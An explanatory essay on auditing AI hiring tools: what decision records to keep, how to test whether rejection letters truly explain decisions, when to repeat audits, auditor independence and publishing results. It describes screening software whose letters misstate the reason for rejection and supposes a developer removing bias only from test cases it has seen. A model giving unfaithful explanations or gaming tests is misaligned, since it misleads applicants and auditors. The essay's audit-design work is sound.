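From December 2027, the EU AI Act will require suppliers of hiring systems to examine their data for bias, and employers to keep the systems' logs for at least six months. Suppliers can generally assess their own compliance, so the Act will not require a yearly outside audit like New York's.

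### What explanations add to an audit

Selection rates can show that women are selected less often than men, but not which rule is responsible. Dan Jurafsky, who worked on the pymetrics study, said the researchers did not know what was causing the disparities. "We can't fix a disparity if we don't know what's causing it," he told Stanford University (2026).

Explanations can help find the cause if the auditor counts them by group. For example, a tally of the reasons in the career-gap screener's letters would show the employer which rule to justify or replace.

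Explanations can also expose a problem that the selection rates miss. The ratio for the software that penalised a women's sports club does not suggest bias, but the rejection letters give the skills test as the reason, and 30 of the 230 rejected women had passed it. An auditor who checked 20 randomly chosen women's letters against their test scores would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one contradiction. The auditor could then look for what the wrongly rejected women had in common.

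Auditing explanations cannot replace checking selection rates, as the career-gap screener's accurate letters show. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) likewise treats its own method as a supplement to group measures. The method examines individual decisions to locate and explain the disparities that those measures reveal.

### What to record for each decision

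An auditor can only test past explanations if the employer has kept what it needs to repeat the decision. The employer should record the following for every applicant:

- the application exactly as the software received it
- the version of the model, its settings, and any prompt, job description or company description it was given
- the score, the decision and the cutoff
- the explanation sent to the applicant, the raw output behind it, and the method and random seeds that produced it
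- any change a recruiter made, with the reason
- the applicant's sex, race and other protected attributes, if the applicant agreed to give them, stored where neither the software nor the recruiter can see them.

*Pramana* (2026) also argues for creating evidence about each candidate when the decision is made, since auditors otherwise have to reconstruct the scoring from logs. This matters especially when an outside company hosts the language model, because it may withdraw the version that scored Ruth. The employer should either secure access to old versions in its contract or run the explanation tests while that version is still available.

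These records contain sensitive information, so the employer should limit who can read them and set a date for deleting them. That date should fall after the deadline for applicants to complain or sue.

### When to repeat the audit

Local Law 144 allows a year between bias audits, but an update can change a tool the day after its audit. Suppose that a month after the audit, an update lowers women's chances of acceptance by 4 percentage points. If 500 women apply each month, the tool will wrongly reject about 220 women in the 11 months before the next audit.

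The employer therefore needs to repeat some tests whenever something important changes. Karvonen and Marks found that even adding a description of the company can matter.

| Event | What to test |
|---|---|
| New model version, prompt, company description or cutoff | Matched pairs and their explanations before the change goes live, then selection rates among real applicants |
| New type of job | New matched pairs written for that job, then its selection rates |
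| New explanation method or letter template | The explanations, including a sample of finished letters |
| Every three months | Selection rates, stated reasons and recruiters' changes, by group and by job |
| Every year | All of the above, by an independent auditor using some new test cases |

Invented applications are suitable for checks before a change goes live, but they cannot replace the checks done afterwards. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a set of tests that uses artificial profiles, describes itself as a screen before deployment, not a compliance audit of an organisation's real applicants.

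The auditor should keep the test cases private and replace some of them each year. Otherwise, a developer could remove a bias from the test cases it has seen and leave the bias in place for everyone else.

### Who performs the audit, and with what access

The employer's staff can run the routine checks, since they will know when a prompt or cutoff has changed. An outsider should do the yearly audit. New York's rule disqualifies auditors who helped develop or distribute the tool, or who work for or have a financial interest in the employer or vendor during the audit.

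An independent auditor can do little without access to the system. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the city's rules don't specify how the auditor gets that access or what evidence to collect. An auditor who receives only a finished table of selection rates can check the arithmetic but not whether the software rejected people for the stated reasons.

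To test explanations, the auditor needs to submit applications to the same version of the software that judged real people, with the same settings. The auditor also needs the records of past decisions and should choose the sample from them. Asking some applicants for the letters they received helps confirm that the company's copies are genuine. The vendor does not have to publish its model, but some tests, such as checking how a company chose among several counterfactuals, also require its code and ranking rule.

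### What counts as a failure

The auditor should decide what counts as failure before seeing any results. A single overall score would be a mistake, because good selection rates could offset misleading letters.

If changing only a protected attribute changes decisions more often than they change by chance when the same application is rerun, the employer should stop using the software for that type of job until it has fixed the problem. This applies whether or not the explanation cites the attribute.

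The employer should investigate any job where the selection-rate ratio is below 0.8, or where a smaller gap is statistically significant. It must then identify the rule responsible and show that the rule predicts performance in the job. If the employer can't show this, or if another rule works about as well and excludes fewer people, it should change the software.

The auditor should test the explanations for a random sample of rejections, using the resubmission test suggested earlier for regulators. A rejection letter fails if making the change it describes does not reverse the decision, or if it omits another factor that reliably changes the decision and is at least as important as the ones it names.

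If 5% of letters are misleading, a random sample of 59 gives the auditor a 95% chance of finding at least one. An auditor who finds one should draw a larger sample and look for similar cases. If none of the 59 is misleading, there may still be rarer problems, so the auditor should report the sample size instead of stating that the explanations are faithful.

### What to publish and correct

The employer should publish the selection rates for each job, with the number of applicants and the number whose sex or race is unknown. If a job has so few applicants that publication could identify them, the auditor can give those figures to the regulator instead. The report should also state how many letters the auditor tested, how many were misleading, which factors those letters left out, and what the employer has changed.

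Gerchick and colleagues found employers posting new audits at the same web address as the old ones, which erased the earlier results. They recommend that employers keep every report online, that the enforcing agency hold copies in one place, and that each report identify the version of the tool. These steps would let outsiders see whether a disparity shrank after an employer claimed to have fixed it.

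Publishing an audit does not help the people the software has already rejected. If the auditor finds that mentioning a sports club led to rejections, the employer should search its records for everyone affected, reconsider their applications and send corrected letters. It should then test the repaired software on new applications, because the repair may have moved the penalty to another detail, such as a women's college.

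### Objections to regular audits

One objection to regular audits is their cost. Arcuschin and colleagues estimate that the automated tests cost no more than a few hundred dollars per model, but experts' time, secure records and legal advice would cost much more. Employers that use the same product could share the cost of testing the underlying model, but each would still need to check its own settings, letters and selection rates. A company that hires five people a year will never have enough applicants for useful selection rates, so it should spend its money on testing matched pairs and auditing explanations.

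A more serious problem is that employers choose and pay their auditors, who may want to be hired again. Gerchick and colleagues describe one auditor that labelled tools "passed" even when demographic data were missing for most applicants. They found no published audit in which this auditor failed a tool. Employers might not have published audits that their tools failed, so this does not prove the auditor was lenient.

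Evidence from pollution audits suggests that changing how auditors are paid can help. In a 2013 study of factories in Gujarat, India, Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned some auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully than those chosen and paid by the factories, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution. A city could similarly charge employers a fee and assign the auditors itself.

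Employers may also use a favorable audit to defend themselves against complaints. One vendor wrote that its audit ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version did not give the number of applicants in each group. A regulator could ban such claims and require every summary to list what the auditor did not test. Courts should treat an audit as evidence only of what it tested, so a favorable selection-rate ratio should not defeat a claim that a rejection letter was false.

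The opposite risk is that honest audits will give applicants evidence for lawsuits, and employers will respond by not looking for problems or by hiding what they find. Lawmakers could reduce penalties for employers that publish a problem and promptly correct it. But they should not protect employers from claims by rejected applicants, because then an employer could discriminate, publish the result and owe those applicants nothing.

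### Whether repeated audits reduce bias

There is little evidence on whether repeated audits make hiring fairer. Gerchick and colleagues found both a 2023 and a 2024 report in 13 cases. Some of the later reports seemed to reuse data from the same period as the earlier ones, and many did not identify the version of the tool. So a better ratio in the second year could reflect a fairer tool, different applicants, or a different choice of data.

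Tests of face-analysis software are more encouraging. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published error rates for three companies' products, which all did worst on darker-skinned women. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test, all three companies had reduced their errors for that group. Two companies that were not in the first audit had high error rates for that group. This suggests that public, repeated tests can push companies to improve, although the companies were not randomly chosen and might have improved anyway. It is also easier to agree on what counts as an error in classifying a face than in rejecting a job applicant.

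New York could produce better evidence. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how automated employment tools affect employees. If the city introduced explanation audits for a randomly chosen half of employers a year before the rest, researchers could compare selection rates, matched-pair results and misleading letters between the two groups.
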